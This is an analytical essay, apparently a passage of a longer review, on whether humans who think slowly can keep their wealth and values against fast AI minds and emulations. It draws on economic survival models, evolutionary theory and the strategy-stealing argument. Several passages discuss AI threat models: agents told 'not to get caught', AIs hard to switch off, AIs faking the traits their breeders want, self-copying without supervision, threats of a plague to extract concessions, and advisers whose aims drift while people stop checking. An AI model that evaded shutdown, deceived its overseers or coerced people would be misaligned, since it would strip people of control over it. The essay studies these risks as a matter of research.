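| Discount per subjective year | 1% | 1% |
| Survival index per calendar year | −0.01 | −10 |
| Wealth after one calendar year with no return, as a multiple of its start | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| The same, if invested money doubles every month | 4,055 | 0.19 |

The fast mind's wealth halves relative to the slow mind's every 25 days. Even if the fast mind started a thousand times richer, the slow one would catch up in a little over eight months. Earning a salary wouldn't change this, because the model counts the present value of the fast mind's future earnings as part of its starting wealth.

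The fast mind spends 1% of its wealth per subjective year, which is modest by its own standards. But an investment that doubles in a calendar month takes 83 subjective years to do so, a return of less than 1% per subjective year. A mind with ordinary human impatience wouldn't save for so low a return.

On this count, the slow mind wins easily only if fast minds keep discounting by the subjective year. Hanson argued in 1994 that fast, cheap copying could make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Some fast lineages will spend less than others, and within a year or so the impatient ones will have lost almost everything to them. The only fast lineages that still matter will then be those that are patient in calendar time.

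Copies may also have less reason to be impatient. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a dollar for the parent does about as much to pass on those genes as two dollars for the child. If a generation lasts 30 years, that alone would lead selection to favour a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. An exact copy carries everything that the original does, so selection among copying lineages wouldn't favour this discount. AI that doesn't come from a human brain might never have had it.

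But in this model, patience and accuracy can't help any competitor, however fast, gain on the slow mind by more than about 1% per calendar year. The slow mind's survival index is −0.01, and the highest possible index is zero, for an investor who knows the truth and doesn't discount at all. A perfectly patient lineage that started with a millionth of the slow mind's wealth would need almost 1,400 years to catch up. If the em era lasts only a year or two, as Hanson guesses, the slow mind would lose about 1% or 2% of its wealth relative to that lineage.

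This result is less comforting if the economy grows fast. Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay within fixed limits, and they warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. The standard formula for saving shows what can go wrong. A person who can invest at a return r will plan for her spending to grow at

(r − ρ) / γ

a year, where ρ is her discount rate and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. Logarithmic utility means that γ is 1, but models of human saving often use 2 or more.

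Suppose the return is 40% a year and two investors are equally patient, each with a discount rate of 1%. With γ at 1, an investor spends 1% of her wealth a year and the rest grows at 39%. With γ at 2, she spends 20.5% a year, because she expects to be much richer later and so sees less reason to save. Her wealth then grows at only 19.5%, and after ten years she has a seventh as much as the first investor. A slow group could avoid this by putting its wealth in a trust that paid out 1% a year whatever the return, provided that the members didn't vote to change the rule as the fund grew.

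### When some bets are impossible

The theorems assume complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on every event that could affect anyone's wealth, and they assume that somebody enforces those claims. Real markets fall well short of this. For example, an investor can't buy a reliable claim that pays out if the courts collapse.

Missing markets can protect the weaker investor, because a better-informed rival needs a way to bet against someone with wrong beliefs in order to take their money. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, construct a case with two investors, one with correct beliefs and the other more impatient and wrong about the odds. At the going prices, neither wants to trade the few assets available, so neither takes the other's wealth. The mistaken investor survives indefinitely and still influences prices. If two investors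 can trade only a riskless loan, wealth can flow to the one who is still learning the odds, while the one who knows them borrows up to the limit.

But when markets are missing, even an investor with correct beliefs can lose everything, as in an example by Blume and Easley that Beker's lecture mentions. Attitudes to risk also matter again. Coury and Sciubba describe an earlier result by Blume and Easley for investors who all save at the same rate. The winners are those who divide their money as a logarithmic investor with correct beliefs would, and a rational investor with a different taste for risk can vanish. Slow owners who put everything in government bonds because the new economy frightened them might lose their share this way, even if they judged the risks correctly and saved as much as anyone.

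Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that limits on trade can make people better off when they disagree about the odds. Two people who are each 99% sure of winning a bet will both want to make it, although one of them has to lose. In complete markets an investor can pledge all her future income on such bets, and if she is wrong about the odds, all of that income eventually goes to her creditors. Blume and colleagues prove that if everyone is equally patient, nobody's spending dwindles to nothing under any allocation that is optimal by the true odds and gives everyone something. In their simulations, some restrictions, such as borrowing limits, do better than complete markets across much of the range they try.

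For a slow group, the same reasoning favours a core holding that members can neither sell nor borrow against, so that it would survive any number of bad bets. But the group would need some way to move it into new assets, since a share of an industry that disappears is worth nothing.

### Can a slow owner buy the whole market?

In the complete-markets model, a slow investor can keep her share without knowing any of the odds by buying every claim in proportion to its price. Then p_s equals π_s, the fraction in the wealth formula is 1, and her wealth changes only by the factor β, whatever happens. If she is as patient as everyone else, her share stays constant forever. She is in effect betting on the wealth-weighted average of everyone's beliefs, which gets more accurate as better-informed investors get richer.

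An index fund, which buys a little of every listed company, is the closest thing to this in practice. Hanson's advice to own a bit of everything follows the same logic. This strategy fails if the best investments are never available to the fund.

In a period of rapid change, much of the growth comes from new firms, which belong to their founders and a few early backers until they are large. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They think the main cause is technology whose value is hard for outsiders to judge. A large investor can afford to investigate it, so it will pay more for a stake than small investors who would be guessing. The trend could also reinforce itself. Firms list their shares to reach more investors, and if a few owners had nearly all the money, firms would have little reason to list.

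Small savers can invest in some private firms through pension funds and other middlemen, but each of these charges a fee. An annual fee of 1% of assets reduces a saver's share of total wealth as fast as growing one percentage point slower would. Insiders also know what a firm is worth before outsiders do. An em running at 1,000 times human speed has almost three subjective years to act on news before a human shareholder reads it the next day. Slow investors who trade shares in individual firms would then tend to buy whatever the insiders wanted to sell.

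Fast agents could get rich even if slow owners began with all the capital, because a lender doesn't know exactly how much each borrower could afford to pay. An AI entrepreneur that borrows at the market rate and earns more than that keeps the difference, which compounds.

How much this matters depends on the size of the leak, meaning the percentage of new wealth that fast newcomers keep each time the economy doubles. Suppose the rest goes to existing owners in proportion to what they have. After a doubling, half of all wealth is new, so a 20% leak reduces the original owners' share by a tenth.

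| Part of new wealth that newcomers keep | Original owners' share after 10 doublings | After 24 doublings | After 100 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 89% | 61% |
| 10% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | practically nothing |

Hanson's em economy would double 24 times in two years. At recent growth rates, the world economy would need more than 500 years to do the same. Someone who spends 1% of their wealth a year loses the same fraction of their share to more patient rivals each calendar year, however fast the economy grows, but a leak takes the same fraction with each doubling. Over two years in Hanson's economy, that person would lose about 2% of their share to more patient rivals, and 71% to a leak that takes a tenth of their gains in each doubling.

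A leak reduces the human-descended share only if the newcomers aren't human-descended and can own things. New fortunes today go to human founders, so they move wealth between people without reducing humans' combined share. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end when the entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Humans' combined share would then hold steady, although most people's individual shares would shrink because only the rich would have had access to the best investments. If AI founders can keep what they earn, the combined share would shrink too.

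The best argument for broad ownership is that newcomers need hardware. If slow owners hold most of the machines, newcomers have to rent them or borrow to buy their own. When many newcomers compete for the same machines, rents rise until most of the profit goes to the owners. But if a new firm needs little hardware to start and can grow out of its own profits, its founders never have to sell anyone a share. Slow owners therefore have better prospects when hardware is scarce and good ideas are common.

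Investors can also get into private firms indirectly. Listed companies own stakes in private ones, and banks lend out small savers' deposits. AI might make it cheaper to value unlisted firms or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap in returns but probably not close it, and that poor investors are even less likely to end up with the higher returns.

Most people today don't own anything close to a market-wide portfolio. According to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans owned no stock at all in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation, because it plays no part in making or running computers and the very rich won't want to live in it.

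### When machines own capital too

The models discussed so far allow any kind of owner. A few recent ones deal specifically with the arrival of AI, and they reach different conclusions about the human share because they assume different things about who may own what.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) is about the years before AI takes over human work. When it does, each household receives some of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth at that moment raised to a power, λ. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the AI labour, so each household's share of the AI labour equals its share of the wealth. If λ is 2, a household with twice the wealth gets four times as much. In that case, if one of two equally sized groups is half as rich as the other, it would have a third of their combined wealth before the change and a fifth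 of their combined AI labour after it.

Households compete to save when they expect wealth to affect who gets the AI labour. In Maresca's baseline case, with λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if wealth has no effect. As in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone gives up spending and nobody gains on anyone else. A group that didn't save more would start the new era with a smaller share. But in the model, all the owners are human households and the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so machines can't dilute anyone's share by copying themselves.

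At first, workers' savings fund part of the investment in automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without those savings. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from capital income and from the income of artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation needs.

In an example with invented numbers, an economy produces 100. Owners of capital receive 40 and save 30% of it, owners of artificial labour receive 30 and save half, and human workers receive the other 30. The two groups of owners save 12 + 15 = 27, so if automation needs an investment of 28, it still depends on workers' savings. Machines then take over more jobs, and output falls to 98. Owners of capital still receive 40, but owners of artificial labour now receive 40 and workers 18. The owners save 12 + 20 =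 32. If the investment needed has risen to 30, their savings can now cover it, even though total output has fallen. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen whenever income shifts strongly enough towards the owners who finance automation.

People with only a wage can become owners by investing their savings until breakaway, when nobody needs those savings any more. Edhan and Hellman also find that a forward-looking investor may begin relying less on workers' savings before they stop being useful, which leaves workers less time to become owners. In their model, artificial labour is something owners hold and never owns anything itself. The model fixes a saving rate for each type of income, so it can't be used to work out how much the slow minds among the owners would choose to save.

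Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, do allow AI to own capital. In one of their scenarios, AI respects human property rights and both people and AI build up physical capital, but they still expect the human share to vanish gradually. They note that for people in one country, it makes no difference whether the gains go to autonomous AI or to foreigners.

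In this framework, output depends on physical capital and on thinking, which can come from people or from AI. Each is of little use without enough of the other. The human part of the dual economy relies on human thinking, helped by AI tools at most, and the supply of human thinking hardly grows. This limits people's output however much capital they add. The AI part can add both capital and thinking, so it keeps growing. If people began with 90% of the capital and their holdings stayed constant while AI's 10% doubled every year, people would own less than 1% of the total after ten years.

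The human share vanishes in this scenario because people use their capital only in the human part of the economy, and it might survive if they could rent that capital to the AI part. Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do all the essential thinking and can copy itself onto any available machine, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and the share of income going to its owners rises towards 100%. Before that, the share going to AI may rise steeply for a while, and a leak to AI owners would be largest then. Once capital is the bottleneck, a person who rented out a data centre would earn about the same return as an AI that owned one.

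If returns were equal, people's share of the wealth would again depend on how much each side saves, which Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave open. Suppose people own 90% of the capital, everyone earns 40% a year, and the AI owners reinvest 99% of their returns. People's share would fall to half in about 14 years if they reinvested 60% of their returns, but would take more than 360 years to fall that far if they reinvested 97.5%.

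## Evolutionary theory: when selection removes human traits

The economic models treat each owner's character as fixed and predict who ends up with the money. Evolutionary theory offers ways to judge how likely competition is to change the owners until nothing recognisably human is left in them.

### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. None of this requires genes. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next, combines the conditions:

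change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many offspring it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between offspring and parent. The covariance term measures selection. It is zero if everyone has the same z, or if z doesn't affect how many offspring anyone leaves. The other term covers changes between parent and offspring from copying errors, learning or redesign.

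Suppose that half of a population of ems spend 20% of their time on play and the rest never play. Players earn less, so each makes 8 copies for every 10 that a non-player makes. The average time spent on play falls from 10% to 8.9% in one generation and to 1.9% in ten. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed, with 25 subjective years to a generation, would complete ten generations in three months.

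Digital minds would easily meet the condition about inheritance. Unlike a child, who inherits none of what its parents have learned, a copied mind starts with everything the original knew when it was copied. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how fast lineages adapt with and without this advantage. In their model, each individual prepares for one of two possible events and leaves offspring only if that event occurs. If the events are equally likely, a lineage grows fastest when its members split evenly between them. Any other split slows growth by its relative entropy from the true odds, the same measure that gives how much an investor's mistaken beliefs slow the growth of their wealth.

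Suppose nearly everyone splits 60:40. A lineage that splits evenly then grows about 2% faster per generation. If it starts as one in a million, selection alone takes about 680 generations to raise it to half the population. That is 17,000 years for people and less than two years for programs that copy themselves daily.

Lineages that pass on what they learn don't have to wait for a rare type to spread, because each can improve itself. Lo and Zhao show that if learning works well enough, lineages adapt even faster when they also make several variants of themselves and keep the best. But if they judge the variants by the wrong standard, trying more of them only leads to the wrong result sooner. A family of ems that always kept the variant that produced the most per hour might soon lose interest in music, even though no one wanted that.

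Minds that pay for hardware out of their earnings would reproduce at different rates, since those that earn more can afford more copies. A rule such as a fixed hardware quota for each lineage would remove these differences. Variation is less certain, because a computer can copy a file exactly.

### Why exact copying isn't enough

Bostrom points out that an em could compare a copy with the original several times before running it. Engineers could practically stop random mutation by encrypting a machine's plans, so that a random change would almost certainly wreck the machine instead of producing a working mutant.

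But copies diverge once they start running. They learn, mature and pick up ideas from each other, and any of these can turn someone who loves leisure into someone who cares only about expanding. Upgrades to memory or mood can have unexpected effects, especially in combination, and so can joining parts of different minds. To prevent this, Bostrom argues, a society might have to ban personal experiment and social change, and he doesn't want to live in such a "fossilized world". Even a ban would come too late, because the population would include from the start some people who would gladly give up leisure to copy themselves many times, as some people alive today would.

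Small changes also add up without selection. If 0.1% of the ems who care about play lost interest in each generation, and nobody changed in the other direction, half would have lost interest after about 690 generations, or 17 years at 40 generations a year. Bostrom says that for values to last, at least as many minds would have to convert back.

### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes. In one, uploads hire outside modules for all their thinking and become what he calls "mindless outsourcers". This begins when engineers learn to isolate part of one mind and connect it to parts of others. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners, so it earns more, and the standard spreads. Whole human-like minds may then have no way left to earn a living.

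Bostrom allows that the most efficient arrangement could be about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module, for example, might work well only with a language module built to match it. But he sees no reason to be confident of this. The human design may be best only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a skill from one head to another or send large amounts of data between them. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists people's inability to outsource their thinking in this way among the technical limits that have preserved human nature so far.

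In Bostrom's scenario, the economy could be rich and complicated with nobody in it conscious. He compares its members to corporations, which people value only for what they do for human beings. He wouldn't object to machines replacing biological people if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered. The scenario he objects to would occur only if outsourcing were more efficient than doing one's own thinking and the efficient combinations lacked consciousness. He claims only that nobody can rule this out.

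In the other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", the workers stay conscious but have no time for humour, love, games or art. These activities helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but dull, intense work might be more useful for that in the future. In a 2014 book, Bostrom thought it unclear whether ems would be happy working all the time, according to a summary, *Superintelligence 18*. Employers would probably copy people who like work, and happiness might make the copies work harder.

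Whether selection removes a trait depends partly on which other traits it is linked to. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), populations of 20 AI agents did arithmetic for pay. When the market charged agents for the length of their output and didn't penalise wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. The drop was a side effect of selection for shorter output, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. In humans, selection for inventive workers would preserve play and curiosity if those traits make people inventive, but would remove them if they only use up time.

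### Why people still dance

Bostrom argues that human preferences are out of evolutionary equilibrium because they evolved in conditions that no longer exist. This is his answer to the objection that people have competed for centuries and still have plenty of fun. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, evolution would probably produce people who wanted more children or disliked birth control, unless a culture with the same effect spread first.

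Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth has been limited by people's modest interest in having children and by how slowly children grow up. Minds that can copy themselves don't have to wait for children to mature, and selection favors those that want to make more copies. Two centuries of rising income are therefore weak evidence about a world with such minds.

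Disequilibrium can't be the whole explanation for fun, though, because people already danced and told jokes in the Stone Age. Biologists often explain such behaviour as a display that is hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden. Art and play might survive among digital minds for the same reason. Bostrom considers this possible but has several doubts.

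Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and ems would copy themselves without mates. The kind of competition does seem to affect behaviour. In simulations in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), AI agents that had to compete for survival spent 9% to 14% of their actions on attacks even under moderate pressure. When all the agents survived and competed for mates, the attacks stopped. But these agents had learned from human writing, so the results show how something with human habits responds to competition rather than what selection would favour after thousands of generations.

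Digital minds may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on an applicant's bank statements than on an expensive watch, and if auditors could inspect a mind directly, most display would be pointless. Even if display continued, it might not be worth having. Bostrom wonders whether it would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. Some human displays are destructive. Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth, and gangs compete by fighting.

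The doubt about auditing seems the most serious, since ems and AI would be much easier to inspect than people. It is weakest for qualities an auditor can't test in advance, such as whether someone will have a good idea next year. A record of past jokes and inventions might still help predict that.

### Lineages whose members don't mind dying

Selection could also remove the instinct for self-preservation, which is more basic than play. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with colonies of ants and bees.

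Superorganisms would get more work out of the same hardware. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an em at its best moment, start a copy from that moment whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks of under an hour. The superorganism could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best one and delete the rest. Ems that cared about their own survival would refuse to take part, or try to escape. With wages barely above the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid these ems for it.

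Shulman thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a party. Self-interest can lead to the same attitude. An em that is about to split in two, and cares equally about both future selves, will want each to care as much about the other as about itself.

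Loyalty of this kind could preserve human values very well. A copy that works for an hour before deletion has little time for its values to change, so the next billion copies can start with the same character as the first. Shulman recommends carefully choosing and testing the earliest ems, in the hope that benevolent ones would found the winning superorganisms.

But a saved mind goes out of date. It has to learn about new tools and customers, and each new saved version includes whatever else changed while it was learning. Shulman also expects strong pressure on competitors to experiment when falling slightly behind could mean losing their hardware. They might have to adopt an alteration that raised output even if it risked insanity or a change of values.

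Even if nothing drifts, only the group's aims last. Its members have given up the fear of death, and most have also given up growing older or having a life outside work. A superorganism founded by a kind person might devote its wealth to kind purposes for thousands of years, while nearly all its hardware ran people who each existed for an hour. Whether that hardware counts as a human-descended share depends on whether a recognisably human trait must appear in the members' lives, or whether it is enough for one to appear in the group's purposes.

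Shulman's argument depends on wages near subsistence and laws that permit deletion. He expects countries that ban deletion to fall behind those that allow it, unless a singleton can enforce the ban everywhere. In a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he extended the argument to intelligent software in general. AI that didn't come from a human brain might not object to deletion in the first place.

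### Wild animals or domestic breeds

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same theory to AI that was never human. His first premise is that competition between companies and between countries will determine which AIs spread, whatever their designers intended. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not.

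In his example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught. The agents with the looser rule have more options, so on average they do better, and other companies copy them. An AI that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off, and both of these can happen without anyone wanting a selfish AI.

People would be poor competitors against AIs. A computer that thinks a million times faster than a person has the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. AIs could also go through several generations in minutes. Hendrycks considers whether AIs would include people in their decisions because diverse groups often judge better than individuals. He doubts it, comparing people in such a group to toddlers on a jury, who would not improve its decisions. Biologists explain most altruism by kinship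 or the prospect of a favour in return, and AIs would have little of either reason to help people.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill dogs that bite people, or prevent those dogs from having puppies. A domestic species differs from a wild one in who controls its reproduction, and so far people have decided which AI systems to build, release and discontinue. Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer if customers and regulators demand safety, as happened with air travel.

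They admit that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might want the AI equivalent. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they went "feral" and competed while copying themselves without supervision. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore requires either feral AI or breeders who select for the wrong traits.

AIs might also learn what their breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this. For natural selection to be the cause of that selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without the breeders noticing and selecting against it.

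Boudry joined a similar debate in the journal PNAS in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry called their view of how close the danger is "overstated". They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone defines measurable signs that a system is moving from one scenario to the other.

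Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers borrow improvements from each other, which mixes lineages and makes AI evolution less like the textbook kind. But bacteria do this too, when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes such borrowing as a way for AI to adapt without waiting for the right mutation. The point may therefore work against Boudry and Friederich, because borrowing makes AI a faster competitor even as it makes Darwin's theory a worse description of AI.

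Boudry and Friederich are right that selection by people need not produce selfish machines. However, the people doing the selecting are under selection too. A company that turns down profitable agents because it dislikes their character may lose business to one that accepts them, and regulation would have to cover both companies. The same applies to ems in Hanson's economy, where lenders decide whom to copy and select for the ability to repay a loan.

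### Could selection stop affecting values?

Boudry and Friederich also suggest that natural selection will matter less as intelligence increases, since a superintelligent AI would have no reason to leave its future to trial and error. Others go further and argue that values would no longer affect competitive success at all.

An animal that prefers play to food starves because it can't foresee the consequences. A sophisticated agent can see that leisure now will leave it with fewer resources later, so it can work as hard as its hardest-working rival and later spend what it gains on whatever it cares about. If every agent does this, an agent that loves music and one that only wants to expand behave alike while the competition lasts. Their values still differ, but the covariance between values and growth is zero, so selection can't favour either. Each would keep the share it had when the agents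 became this sophisticated.

This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy. It also requires that their values not change while they wait. An em that puts off all play for 500 subjective years is one of Bostrom's joyless workers for that whole time, and may no longer want to play by the end. Biological people can't put off eating for that long, although they might have machines compete for them.

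Agents must also pass their values on to each new version of themselves, and some values are harder to pass on than others. An agent that only wants its successors to be powerful can adopt any new design that works, but one that wants its successors to love music has to check each design first and reject some that would have made it richer. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats inherent disadvantages of good values as the hardest version of the problem.

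How much the checking matters depends on how much it slows growth and how much growth remains. The Sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If the energy needed per machine stayed the same, hardware could double about 44 times before it used all of that. Suppose a careful lineage and a careless one start with equal holdings, and the careless one doubles its holdings 44 times.

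| How much checking slows the careful lineage's growth | Its share at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 50% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% |

If checking descendants' values barely slows a lineage's growth, its values have almost no effect on its competitive success. If checking slows growth by a tenth, selection removes most of the careful lineage's share within this solar system. Nobody knows how much checking would slow growth. Digital minds could be copied exactly and inspected directly, which would make checking easier for them than for human parents. But they can also redesign themselves far more thoroughly, so there is more to check.

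If selection continues to affect values, it may not remove all the human ones. In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge asked which would survive. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which a single AI becomes far more powerful than everything else, from "AI polytheism", in which many compete. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) starts from the writer Scott Alexander's fear that competition among AIs that copy themselves very quickly would eliminate everything people value.

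However, competition produced human kindness and curiosity in the first place. Cooperation is advantageous in many environments, so selection might produce it again. But people learned to cooperate mostly with others of roughly equal power, and they have treated weaker species much worse. Fast agents could likewise be honest and generous with each other and still have no use for slow ones.

The number of competitors may also matter. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that, at an earlier workshop, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare, for example when only two states compete. An economy in which anyone can start a new lineage by copying a file would have many more competitors.

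## Strategic arguments: can a slow owner act through fast agents

The townspeople who were losing their share of the hardware to a lineage of trading programs could use trading programs of their own. If their programs are as good as the rival ones and reinvest as much, both fortunes grow at the same rate, however slowly the townspeople think. Having fast agents compete on their behalf is the main hope for slow minds.

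Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. If you hire a security guard to protect your children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, your care for the children directs it, and the children are what you value. The children don't need to be able to fight off a burglar themselves. Most workers today fill all three roles, because they work for their own welfare, but different parties can fill each role.

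Carlsmith expects the labour of biological humans to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. Human values could still compete if AI did the earning, negotiating and fighting, then handed over the proceeds for people to enjoy on hardware set aside for them. He finds this picture strange and perhaps wrong in several ways, but worth taking seriously. Under this arrangement, an owner might control half of all hardware, running human minds on a fiftieth of that half and AI delegates on the rest. All of this hardware would count towards the owner's share, but only while the owner could still redirect it.

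### Copying the winner's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives the argument that delegation could work. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". An AI is unaligned if its aims aren't those of the people it was supposed to serve, and influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or hardware. For example, an AI working for people can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and pay the profits to those people.

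Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and every group copies what the AI does. By symmetry, each group can expect to end up with as much as the AI, so the humans together can expect to keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

Delegating to fast agents works better for a majority than for a minority. A group can gain by dealing mainly with others who share its values, and Christiano notes that a majority can copy this strategy but a minority can't. Slow owners would therefore be safer hiring good delegates while they still own most of the world than waiting until they own only 1%.

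Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

| Exception | What could go wrong for humans | How serious he thinks it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment | People can't make AI pursue their aims, so they can't compete through it | The most important |
| Drift between generations | Descendants want different things | Important in the past, but not a great worry |
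| Institutions | Organisations further their own agendas | Real, but smaller than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | A rival threatens people's lives | People could go into storage as an extreme measure |
| Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what the owner wants | Isolation would help, but at a high cost |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies may win converts more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
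| Bargaining | A 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure, possibly a big problem |
| Recklessness | A rival accepts risks that others won't | Probably not a big problem |
| Unity | Rivals with simple, explicit goals cooperate better | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations may matter too | No obvious effect |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on things other than future influence | A one-time loss |

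The computer engineer Wei Dai commented that the assumption is better understood as a goal, since people could work to make it true. Christiano agreed that the goal should have its own name.

To illustrate the last exception in the table, suppose the AI devotes its whole 1% to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1 unit in the contest against 9.9, and can expect about 9% of the future instead of 1%. Humans take this loss only once if they set aside a fixed fund for their own enjoyment, but it compounds every year if they keep spending a larger share of their returns than the AI does.

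### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith's talk is mostly about ways that good values could lose even if alignment were solved. An obvious one is that a rival willing to lie, cheat and steal has options that an honest delegate lacks. Slow owners could tell their delegates to do the same, but they depend on the law more than anyone, since they couldn't defend their property themselves. It would be worse if the most productive arrangement were itself bad, such as a workforce of minds that suffer. Owners who copied it would keep their hardware by doing something they had wanted to use the hardware to prevent. Carlsmith thinks the success of free societies is weak evidence that this won't happen, because it covers about a century and few of the possible political systems.

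Frail bodies are a problem mainly because they invite threats. Christiano imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and threatens to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. People can't make the same threat in return, although machines rely on complicated infrastructure that may be just as vulnerable. Storing people and reviving them later would remove this weakness. Storing emulations costs almost nothing, but an owner in storage can't supervise any agents.

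If a delegate's instructions are to do whatever its owner wants, a rival may also be able to redirect it by persuading the owner. Rich people could protect themselves by talking to others only in a controlled setting, but most would hate that. The delegate itself may be the hardest persuader to avoid. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that influences a person only through advice, and treats the person's reliance on that advice as a quantity that changes over time. The safety of restricting an AI to answering questions must then be proved from the model rather than assumed.

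Suppose an owner overrules her adviser on half of all decisions in the first year. The advice is good, so she overrules it a fifth less often each year. After ten years she overrules it about 5% of the time and has had little practice at making decisions herself. If the adviser's aims have changed by then, she may not notice.

Careless rivals also save resources by not checking whether their delegates' values drift. Slow owners in the past had no way to make such checks. Christiano gives the example of a 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future, who could do little except influence the culture a bit and hope. A delegate that lasted for centuries and copied itself exactly would give its owner a means of control that the noble lacked.

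Carlsmith also worries that agents who reflect less might win. How much this hurts a slow owner depends on what her delegates may do while she reflects. If they can go on collecting hardware while she spends a year considering what a good future would be, reflecting does not put her behind. This is why Christiano stresses flexible influence. If they have to wait for her answer while everyone else's wealth doubles monthly, she ends the year behind by a factor of about 4,000. She may be unable to postpone some decisions, such as whether to make a binding agreement with a rival or launch the first probes to other stars.

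### Waste that nobody wants and waste that somebody wants

Some contests leave every side worse off. For example, two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and more money. Carlsmith calls these negative-sum dynamics. They can be very hard to stop, but a reliable agreement would benefit all sides, and fast delegates might be better than people at making agreements and checking that others keep them.

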